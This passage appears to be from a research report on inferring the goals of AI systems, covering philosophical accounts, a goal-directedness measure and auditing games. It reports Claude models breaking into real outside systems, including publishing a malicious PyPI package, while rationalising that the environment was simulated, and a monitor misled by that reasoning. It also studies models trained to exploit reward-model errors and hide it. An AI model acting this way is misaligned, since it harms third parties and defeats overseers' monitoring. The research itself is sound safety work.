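On Daniel Dennett's account, we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Most people predict a chess program's moves by assuming that it wants to win, and they don't need to find anything inside the program that corresponds to wanting. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) infer from this account that two interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Leela's policy is easier to predict if we assume that it prefers safety, and the full engine is easier to predict if we assume that it wants to win, so Dennett's account allows both interpretations.

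Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. Suppose the assistant has learned both to keep code short and to leave flaws that reviewers miss, and it chooses the less secure password function, which is also the shorter one. Either preference would favour that function. On a causal account, the assistant intended the flaw only if the preference for flaws produced the choice. Someone who follows Dennett could distinguish the two preferences only by asking which better predicts the assistant's other choices, such as which function it picks when the secure one is shorter.

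A causal account doesn't require internal evidence, though. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) notes that Davidson's own 1973 programme for interpreting a person used only behaviour. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version that gave the interpreter every physical fact about the person. Nobody can collect all those facts about a human brain, but researchers can record nearly everything a network computes, so they are closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter than psychologists have been.

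Some philosophers require more than prediction or causation before calling a state an intention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, warns against treating behaviour that looks intentional as evidence of real intentionality. It cites Montemayor's argument that GPT-3 had no communicative intentions, because it had no communicative goals and could not take part in an exchange with a shared purpose.

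Investigators can often leave open whether an internal state is an intention in the full human sense. Chalmers proposes a weaker notion of representing and aiming that doesn't require a mind. Under this notion, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. An assistant that aimed at an undetected backdoor in this weaker sense, and worked toward it, would be just as dangerous as one that wanted it as a human would.

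### Reading beliefs and desires from internals

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition, such as "this function leaks the password", with an attitude toward it. Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers need to identify both parts, and that finding active concepts is not enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, it could be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. Even the complete proposition could be something the system believes, wants, or is supposing for the sake of argument.

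Most feature names identify concepts at best. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active when a model flattered its user, and labelled it "sycophancy". As Chalmers points out, a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the feature may mark a behavioural tendency rather than a goal of flattering them.

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term aim, meaning a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for the coding assistant might list the goal of passing review and a credence of 0.9 that reviewers will miss the leak. Chalmers expects this work to take decades and warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade the logging.

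Most theories of what an internal state represents include two criteria. The first is information, meaning that the state correlates with something in the world. The second is use, meaning that the state drives behaviour directed at that thing. Probes test for information, and interventions test for use. In a case Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could tell whether a black tile was on a given square. When they changed the activations to indicate a white tile, the network made moves that suited the altered board. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence that the network represents the tile than the probe result alone.

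Goals are harder to identify than beliefs because training a probe requires examples in which the answer is already known. The researchers who trained the Othello probe could get the colour of each tile from the board, but to train a probe for goals they would need cases in which they already knew what the system wanted. The use criterion helps a little. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. But an investigator who applies this test must first work out what the system believes, and a mistake there leads to a mistake about the desire.

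### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They call a system's decisions goal-directed toward a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, to the extent that assuming the system is optimising $U$ predicts those decisions well. The measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

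where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains, for every achievable level of success at $U$, the most random behaviour that reaches that level. This allows for systems that pursue a goal badly. The score is the average improvement in prediction from assuming that the system pursues $U$ with some degree of skill instead of choosing at random.

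A mouse starts in the middle of a maze, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. It gains 1 for reaching the cheese and loses 1 otherwise, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model in the set also predicts 80%, so the expected log-probability of the mouse's choice is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's score. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

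Changing the situations can change the score, even though rescaling the utility function doesn't. Suppose another mouse always runs right. It scores 0.69 in a maze where the cheese is always on the right, but 0 in one where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of each level wherever the coin was, would have had much the same pattern of scores. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that only fit a particular set of situations.

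The score also depends on which outcome investigators choose. If they allow any utility function over a system's own actions, every predictable system gets the maximum score, because one of those functions rewards exactly what the system does. Investigators would therefore have to score the coding assistant on an outcome outside the text it writes, such as whether reviewers approve the program.

Even then, the score may not distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one outcome only through another, it will score at least as high for goal-directedness toward the intermediate outcome as toward the final one. If the assistant can influence approval only through test results, a high score for test results doesn't show whether it is pursuing those results for their own sake or to gain approval.

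Enlarging the goal region in a small grid world lowered the score for the true reward, even though the agent still behaved optimally, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares in the region and so appeared to pursue a narrower goal than the real one.

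### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that any score of this kind describes how well a chosen model fits the system, rather than measuring an objective property of the system. Their objections apply to readings of the system's internals as well as to readings of its behaviour.

They begin by asking what exactly the mouse wants. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat it now or save it for later, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it in under an hour. Any description of a goal can be given an extra condition that the behaviour so far also satisfies. The coding assistant might aim to write secure code, or code that passes the company's scanner, and both descriptions would fit most of its work equally well.

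This problem is serious for anyone who wants the one correct description, but less so for an overseer, who only needs to separate descriptions that would lead to different decisions. An investigator can construct a case where secure code and code that passes the scanner differ, by planting a flaw that the scanner is known to miss. It may not matter for this release whether the assistant wants security for its own sake or because secure programs keep their users. People also manage with imprecise descriptions of goals. A guard can say that a burglar wants to get in without knowing which window the burglar prefers.

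### Goals out of reach

A mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none may wander just as a mouse with no interest in cheese would. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns. In each case, nobody can tell random behaviour from the best possible pursuit of the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is zero whenever a system's decisions cannot affect the utility. This covers the stone and seems to cover the black hole too, since both moves lead to the same value and the goal gives no reason to predict one over the other. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in such a case, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues intend the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a low score doesn't prove there is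 no goal. For example, a prisoner in a locked cell may want to escape and give no sign of it. Internal readings might help in such cases, because they don't require the system to be able to act on what it wants.

Rajcic and Søgaard mention another partial remedy, from Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could have done. The problem is harder still when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The assistant would pose a similar problem if its graders changed their methods in response to its programs.

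### Different mechanisms for one goal

Two systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal mechanisms, and one system may have several. A probe that recognises cheese-seeking in one mouse may therefore fail on another. A system may also have no explicit representation of its goal for a probe to find. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 study in which neurons in mice tracked the animals' progress through a task, so the mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

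Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether goals leave a recognisable trace by training up to 1,000 small feed-forward networks, each on one of two classification tasks. The data for each task came from a different pair of bell-shaped clusters, and a linear boundary was enough to separate the classes. They then gave the networks' raw weights to other classifiers, both linear and non-linear, to identify which task each network had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, the classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but acknowledge that the classifiers' limitations might explain the failure.

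That limitation probably explains much of the result. A network's weights fully determine its behaviour. If the two tasks require different boundaries, running a network on both datasets would usually reveal which task it had learned, so the weights must contain that information. If the tasks require the same boundary, there is no difference in behaviour to detect. The result shows that the information is hard to extract from a raw list of weights.

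The difficulty arises partly because separately trained networks can arrange the same computation differently. Ten hidden units in a layer can be put in 3,628,800 different orders without changing the function the network computes, but each order gives a different list of weights. A probe normally avoids this problem because it reads activations from one network while that network works on known inputs, so each position in the list has the same role every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a universal goal detector, such as one that researchers train on small models and then apply to a superhuman one, but weak evidence against being able to read a single network's target during a task. The networks also only sorted points into classes, so they had no outcome to bring about and no means to choose between.

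### Goals that depend on the environment

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a system's internals don't completely fix its goal. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese while being aware only of something yellow. If someone replaced the cheese with yellow plastic, the mouse's internal state would be the same, but we might describe its goal differently. In another, a therapist tells a client that the client really wants recognition.

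Chalmers, who takes the same problem from the philosophy of language, offers two ways to handle it. Investigators can include facts about the environment in the evidence, or they can limit their claim to the part of the content that depends only on internal states and say that the system seeks "the yellow thing" or "the clear liquid around here". For the coding assistant, they might report that it seeks a certain pattern in the test output and leave open whether this amounts to seeking the users' approval. Such a report would often be enough to predict what the assistant will do next.

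### Useful without being exact

Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that goal measures are useful heuristics even if goals are elusive in theory. They ask only that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. Chalmers grants that belief and desire may be crude categories, but argues that something like them will remain useful. He argues that a purely algorithmic explanation of a system would be hard for people to follow and wouldn't explain why the system acted.

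Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and observe how their behaviour develops, without assuming that the systems have mental states. This would catch dangerous behaviour whatever we call its cause. But the method depends on the simulation resembling real use and on the system behaving as it would in a real situation.

### Degrees of evidence

If an attribution can be more or less well supported, investigators can discuss the evidence for a goal without first deciding whether the assistant really has it. The criteria of information and use, together with the problem of changing situations, suggest four levels of evidence. The table applies these levels to the claim that the assistant aims to leave an attacker a way into the program.

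| Level of evidence | Possible finding | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | A probe detects the password leak in the assistant's activations | The assistant registers the flaw but nothing depends on it |
| The information is used | Suppressing the detected state makes the assistant write the safer version | A narrow reaction to this kind of prompt |
| The effect persists | The same thing happens in other programs and programming languages | A broad habit of writing one kind of flaw |
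| It steers choices when means change | When a scanner blocks the leak, the assistant finds another way to let the attacker in | The way in may serve some further aim |

In the grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues, probes could find the goal's position, but patching a single layer never changed a move. The probes therefore showed that the information was present, but not that the agent used it. The evidence that Leela's policy favors safety is stronger because steering changed its moves, but the preference mostly disappeared once the engine added search.

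Evidence that a system changes its means to reach the same outcome would go furthest toward satisfying both Dennett's and Davidson's accounts. Only a description that includes the outcome predicts what the system will try next, as Dennett's account requires. Interventions could then show that a state representing the outcome produces the new attempts, as Davidson's requires. But this level of evidence is also the easiest for a system to miss for irrelevant reasons, since it may have the goal but lack the skill to find another route.

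### Claude models that broke into real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines in detail what models were pursuing when they caused real harm. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target and retrieve a secret. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

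In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. A second model, which Anthropic has not released, attacked neighbouring systems in search of the secret after its assigned target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into an outside system, but Anthropic examined that case in less depth.

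In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three cases. Anthropic treated them as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now judged that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, which it defines as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate.

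### What the models were trying to do

The best-supported interpretation is that the models were trying to complete their exercises. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI, so it tried many providers. When it needed a phone number, it looked for one and tried to find money to pay for it. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. After PyPI removed the package, the model was preparing another when the session ended. It kept changing its methods to pursue the same objective, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit.

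The models' persistence depended partly on whether they could stop. Anthropic replayed the unreleased model's transcript with an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model abandoned the task within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abort when its target became unreachable, but another configuration error prevented it from doing so, and it tried to give up seven more times. "Retrieve the secret" is therefore too coarse a description of what these models pursued. "Retrieve the secret unless there is a permitted way to stop" fits better, at least for the unreleased model.

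### Evidence for recklessness

Mythos 5 could have attacked real systems through an honest mistake, through recklessness, or because it wanted to do harm. Each explanation implies a different response to evidence that the systems were real. If the model honestly believed that everything was simulated, strong evidence that the internet was real should have made it hesitate. If it wanted to harm real systems, proof that they were real should not have stopped it. If it was reckless, it would have continued despite a serious possibility of harm but might have stopped once the harm was certain.

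Anthropic tested this by editing transcripts and running the model again from the edited point. In one test, the edit added stronger signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking certificate information, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still took the unauthorised action in about 45%. When Anthropic instead inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

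This pattern fits recklessness better than the alternatives. The plain statement may have worked partly as a hint about the rules of the exercise, so it doesn't prove that the model stopped out of concern for others. But a model that sought to harm real systems would have had no reason to stop. The replays were also short and began after many earlier actions by the model, which may have encouraged it to continue.

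Mythos 5's restraint also depended on how recently it had been reminded of its limits. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An investigator who tested it only with fresh reminders would have overestimated how well it respected limits.

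For Opus 4.7, the important question was whether it had permission. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In unedited replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old barely changed the rate, to about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, mostly browsing and other reading, and an explicit prohibition in the user's instructions reduced it to zero. Checking whether it had permission would have changed what the model did, but it raised the question in only 1.5% of replays. The model was therefore reckless about authorisation, and there is much less uncertainty about what it believed.

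### Biased reasoning or a reasonable guess

The case for recklessness would be weaker if Mythos 5 had good reason to think it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation and asked whether the output came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In the original transcript, the model had clearly labelled only 1% as real in its reasoning.

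That comparison overstates the bias. The copies were asked directly, whereas the original model could ignore the matter and did so in 27% of cases. Its prompt also said that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Much of its training took place in simulated environments, so it may have learned that this suspicion is usually right.

The change over time is more convincing, because the prompt was the same throughout. When the researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, it said they might in up to about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to the plan. By action 250, this had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence that the internet was real had been growing. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it called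 the 5% estimate a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1% or 2% without learning anything new.

Internal readings added little. In 44 of 234 places where Mythos 5's reasoning called the environment simulated, a natural language autoencoder's description suggested that the environment was real. A second tool found activations associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in such passages, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own, which seems right because the autoencoder can invent details. The model was also reading output from real systems, so a description could mention that they were real without showing that the model believed it.

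The unreleased model's readings have a similar problem. In 210 answers, the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on, and 10 of these had a stable signal of rationalisation. The researchers found no such signal in answers where the model acknowledged the targets were real and stopped. If they used only the 15 answers to the same question in which the model stopped, they would have found no signal about half the time even if both groups had the same underlying rate.

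Simulations gave some evidence that the recklessness persisted beyond one transcript. In a recreated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 also tried to get past the limits of its test environment in 59% of runs on ordinary software and data tasks. But in the recreated exercise, the models took severe actions only after correctly concluding that at least part of the situation was fake. This is a problem for Rajcic and Søgaard's proposal to rely on simulation, since a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a simulation.

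### Evidence about concealment

The finding that the models did not conceal their actions rests mainly on transcripts of every command they ran and the reasoning they wrote. Anthropic found no attempt in the transcripts to hide evidence or evade oversight. This is fairly good evidence, because the transcripts would have recorded a model deleting a log or falsifying a report. The recreated exercise also gave models a chance to deceive simulated code reviewers, but the rates Anthropic reported combine deception with other severe actions.

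It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was candid about its beliefs. The share of its answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when a question was presented as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people. The difference is modest, and wording affected the model's answers in other ways too. Still, if we suspected concealment, we would look for reports that change with their expected audience, and the assessment's finding about actions doesn't rule out concealment.

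The model's reasoning could also mislead an overseer even if the model did not intend it to. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems, built from another Claude model, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning for a monitor. Investigators could test this directly by telling some copies of the model that a monitor will read their reasoning and others that nobody will, then comparing what the copies write and do.

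## Testing the procedure on models with a known objective

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had acted recklessly, but there is no known answer to check that judgement against. Investigators auditing the coding assistant would have the same problem, and might never find out if they wrongly concluded that it was writing code to get high scores from its grader. They can, however, test their methods on models whose objective somebody already knows.

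In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a chosen objective. A second group, which knows nothing about that training, investigates the model and reports what it seems to be pursuing. The first group then grades the report against the objective it chose.

### Teaching a model to please reward models

Anthropic ran the best-known game of this kind in 2025, using the model that added chocolate to an omelette. The researchers wanted a model that does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when it knows users would not want it. They chose this objective because it could plausibly arise by accident if a model learned its reward model's mistakes and began to aim for a high score.

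The researchers invented 52 errors for reward models to make. Besides the preference for chocolate, the list includes a preference for Python variable names in a style that Python programmers avoid, and a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs and other documents that attributed the discovery of these errors to a fictional Oxford study. Training on the documents taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about the errors but did not yet teach it to exploit them.

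The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with example answers and then by reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 preferences. The other five errors appeared only in the documents. The model sometimes admitted its objective when asked, which would have made the game too easy. The researchers therefore taught it that reward models heavily penalise such admissions, and included hostile questioning in its reinforcement learning.

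### One objective or 47 habits

A model that exploits 47 errors may only have learned a separate habit for each one. To rule this out, the researchers checked whether the model also exploited the five errors they had held back. It began to do so during the later training, although no example or reward had encouraged it.

They also gave the model several news articles and asked a question about one of them. Another article reported a newly discovered bias in reward models, such as rating answers higher for needless code blocks. The model often worked this bias into its answer. To check whether it had simply become more suggestible, the researchers repeated the test with articles about the biases of other judges, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, and compared the results. The difference was near zero before the model learned to exploit the errors and rose during that training. Models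 trained without the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

This is strong evidence for a general objective in Anthropic's sense of the word, which requires only that a model behave consistently with pursuing something across many settings, including new ones. The model doesn't have to represent the objective internally, so the definition is closer to Dennett's account than to Davidson's.

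### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model. In the first phase, they looked for anything concerning. In the second, they had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute the habit to known errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, and one of them agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the fictional errors.

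| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Features, plus answers that the team had started for the model | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Answers that the team had started for the model, and keyword searches | 6 | 10 |
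| 4 | Prompts only | Not discovered | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher found the first team's solution by entering the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the features most active at the full stop. After almost 200 features, the researcher reached one that responded to text about reward-model biases. The training examples for that feature included the synthetic documents, which made up only 0.01% of the pretraining sample.

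The third team started the model's answers with a fake hidden note in which the model reminded itself not to mention something, and let the model finish the sentence. Some completions mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found a synthetic document through a different clue, the name Carlos Mendoza, which the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing.

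The fourth team noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average, but the team found less than 15% of the behaviours and never identified the cause. Without the data, it could not rule out that developers had trained in each quirk separately.

Three wins out of four overstates the evidence. Anthropic had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but split it in two after one member solved the game before most of the others were awake, so the first team existed because it had already succeeded. Its 90 minutes show how quickly the technique can work in a favorable case, and the second team's 31 researcher-hours may be closer to a typical result.

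### What did the work

Access to the training data made the biggest difference. Once a team had found the synthetic documents, it could read the list of errors or ask the model for it. Anthropic later discovered that a small search model with no access to the audited model could find the documents using the first team's sentence as a query, and one of them was the 20th closest match. The feature may therefore have matched text about misbehaving AI to similar text, as a search engine would.

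In some cases, sparse autoencoders revealed links that searching the data would have missed. According to Anthropic's summary, searching with the chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes, while the autoencoder features linked it to reward models. Two such features were also active in over 90% of ordinary chats at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had written anything.

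Some methods that needed only the model's text also worked. The model revealed crucial information in 11.4% of samples when it continued a plain document about an assistant with strange habits. It did so in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 0.2% when it wrote the assistant's side. But it also mentioned the errors in 2.4% of samples when it received no prompt. It had recently been trained on many documents about them, so getting it to mention them may have been unusually easy.

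None of the teams had the simulated reward model, so the game tested only half of the procedure this report has followed. With it, they could have seen that it rewarded chocolate in recipes but neither rewarded nor penalized verses about the poem itself, which the policy wrote anyway. They would then have had to explain why the policy had learned a habit that the reward model did not reward. One possible explanation is that the policy was acting on a belief about what reward models reward.

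### A repeat without the training data

A real objective may not come from documents that anyone can find. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to test whether natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, could reveal the model's motivation directly. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the same kind of model, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded its reports. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models.

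According to Anthropic, agents that had the autoencoder but not the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents that had neither won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to show a quirk, read descriptions of the model's activations during that answer, and found one that described the quirk as a known reward-model bias.

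The autoencoder had not trained on the synthetic documents, but it began as a copy of the audited model, which had. This was fair, since investigators could do the same with a real model. But the autoencoder could put the objective into words partly because the audited model had trained on documents that stated it.

Earlier work also helped the researchers choose where to look. It had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network, so they took activations from there. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included individual quirks but not reward models. An investigator who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, and might stop at one where the descriptions covered only the quirks.

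Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could also search the data from later training. Agents with access to both expected misbehaviour to come from the later stages, so they spent their time there. With only the pretraining data, a search for "reward model" often found the documents almost at once, and the autoencoder did not help.

### What an audit that finds nothing is worth

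Suppose an investigator believes there is a 10% chance that the coding assistant has a hidden objective, and that an audit would find such an objective 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If $p$ is the prior probability and $s$ the success rate, the probability of a hidden objective after an audit that finds nothing is

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

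With these numbers, it is 0.085 / 0.985, or 8.6%, so the audit has barely changed the investigator's opinion. The table gives the result for other priors and success rates.

| Prior probability | 3% success rate | 15% success rate | 90% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97% | 0.85% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49% | 46% | 9.1% |

Repeated audits would use the same tools on the same model, so they would probably fail for the same reasons. If fifteen audits were independent and all found nothing, they would reduce a 10% prior probability of a hidden objective to just under 1%. But suppose the tools can never detect four-fifths of hidden objectives and detect the rest 75% of the time. The average success rate is still 15%, yet no number of repetitions could bring the probability below about 8%. The 2026 result comes from repeated audits of one kind of model with one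 objective, so it does not show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

The calculation also assumes no false alarms, which the experiment could not measure because every model audited had a hidden motivation. If auditors wrongly reported a hidden motivation in 5% of models without one, then with a 10% prior only a quarter of their reports would be correct. Investigators can reduce this risk by testing a report's predictions. For example, if they suspect that a model is exploiting reward-model errors, they can tell it about a new error and see whether its answers change.

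### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They varied how they trained the models to show the behaviour and how they trained them to deny it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

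With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the network's internals. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training in denial. On models that had received the stronger training, the same tools slightly lowered the agent's average success rate.

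Even with good evidence, the auditing agent didn't always guess correctly. One audited model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The agent found features related to competitive programming, but then asked general questions about puzzles and code. It also followed false leads from noisy tools. A more capable agent might use the evidence better and follow fewer false leads, so these results may underestimate how useful the tools are.

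In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated how often a model shows a behaviour from how easily investigators can read it from the activations. They gave models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models that learned it by imitating another quirky model's answers. When the researchers worked the quirk into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, the oracles identified it 10.8% of the time.

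In these tests, the oracles could compare the quirky model with one that lacked the quirk, but investigators of a deployed system often have no such reference. *Activation Oracles* had reported that the oracles beat other interpretability tools on models trained to keep secrets, but that ranking may depend heavily on how researchers planted the secrets. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of how realistic a model with planted behavior is correlate with how well auditors do on it, but did not establish that realism causes the difference.

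### Classifiers that behave identically

A more controlled test uses two classifiers that give the same answer on every available example but rely on different cues. Investigators must decide which one uses the intended cue. Because the answers match, they can only work this out by examining the classifiers' internals.

In one demonstration, researchers trained a small language model to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels fit gender as well as profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier's answers matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62%. The researchers could have discovered this reliance on gender without the balanced set. They found the 67 sparse autoencoder features that most affected the answers, inspected them, and judged that 55 concerned gender. Switching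 those 55 off raised accuracy on profession to 89%, and retraining the final layer as well raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

This went well because anyone can recognise a feature for female pronouns. Telling a direct translator from a human simulator, as in the example of the diamond in the vault, would be much harder. Investigators might have to separate the features "true" and "true according to intelligent people", and every example that activates one might also activate the other. Detecting a classifier that relies on the camera instead of the diamond looks more practical, since investigators would only have to check whether its answer depends on the camera.

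For the coding assistant, investigators could start with two graders that agree on all short programs, one that checks whether code is secure and one that checks whether it looks secure. If interpretability methods could not distinguish the two graders, their results on the assistant would be hard to trust.

### Objectives that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had designed. In one case, the model Gemma gave the wrong range for a short function that generates random numbers. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", so the misleading names were causing it. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read transcripts of cases like this and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would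 change the behaviour.

Giving the agent activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders didn't help. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, among many details that had no effect. A lasting objective might be more like the planted quirks, since it could be active in unrelated conversations. The result is therefore stronger evidence about explaining individual mistakes than about finding goals. It is still discouraging, because some of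 the same researchers and tools had succeeded in the auditing games.

A superhuman system would also differ from the game's model in ways that mostly make concealment easier. The 2025 model had 52 quirks that anyone could notice, while the assistant might have flaws that no reviewer can see. The 2025 model was trained only briefly for secrecy, and Anthropic's researchers expect better-trained models to resist some of the methods that worked on it. In the 2026 repeat, the auditor was a much newer and more capable model than the one it audited, but a superhuman system's auditor might be less capable than the system itself.

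Success in an auditing game is therefore better evidence of what a method can do at best than of how reliably it would work on a superhuman system. Failure is more informative, because a method that can't find a planted objective with a simple name, in a model weaker than the auditor, is unlikely to find a harder one.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, no longer believes that the field offers a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The idea is appealing because a deceptive system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but should find it harder to fake its own computations. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that this reasoning applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability.

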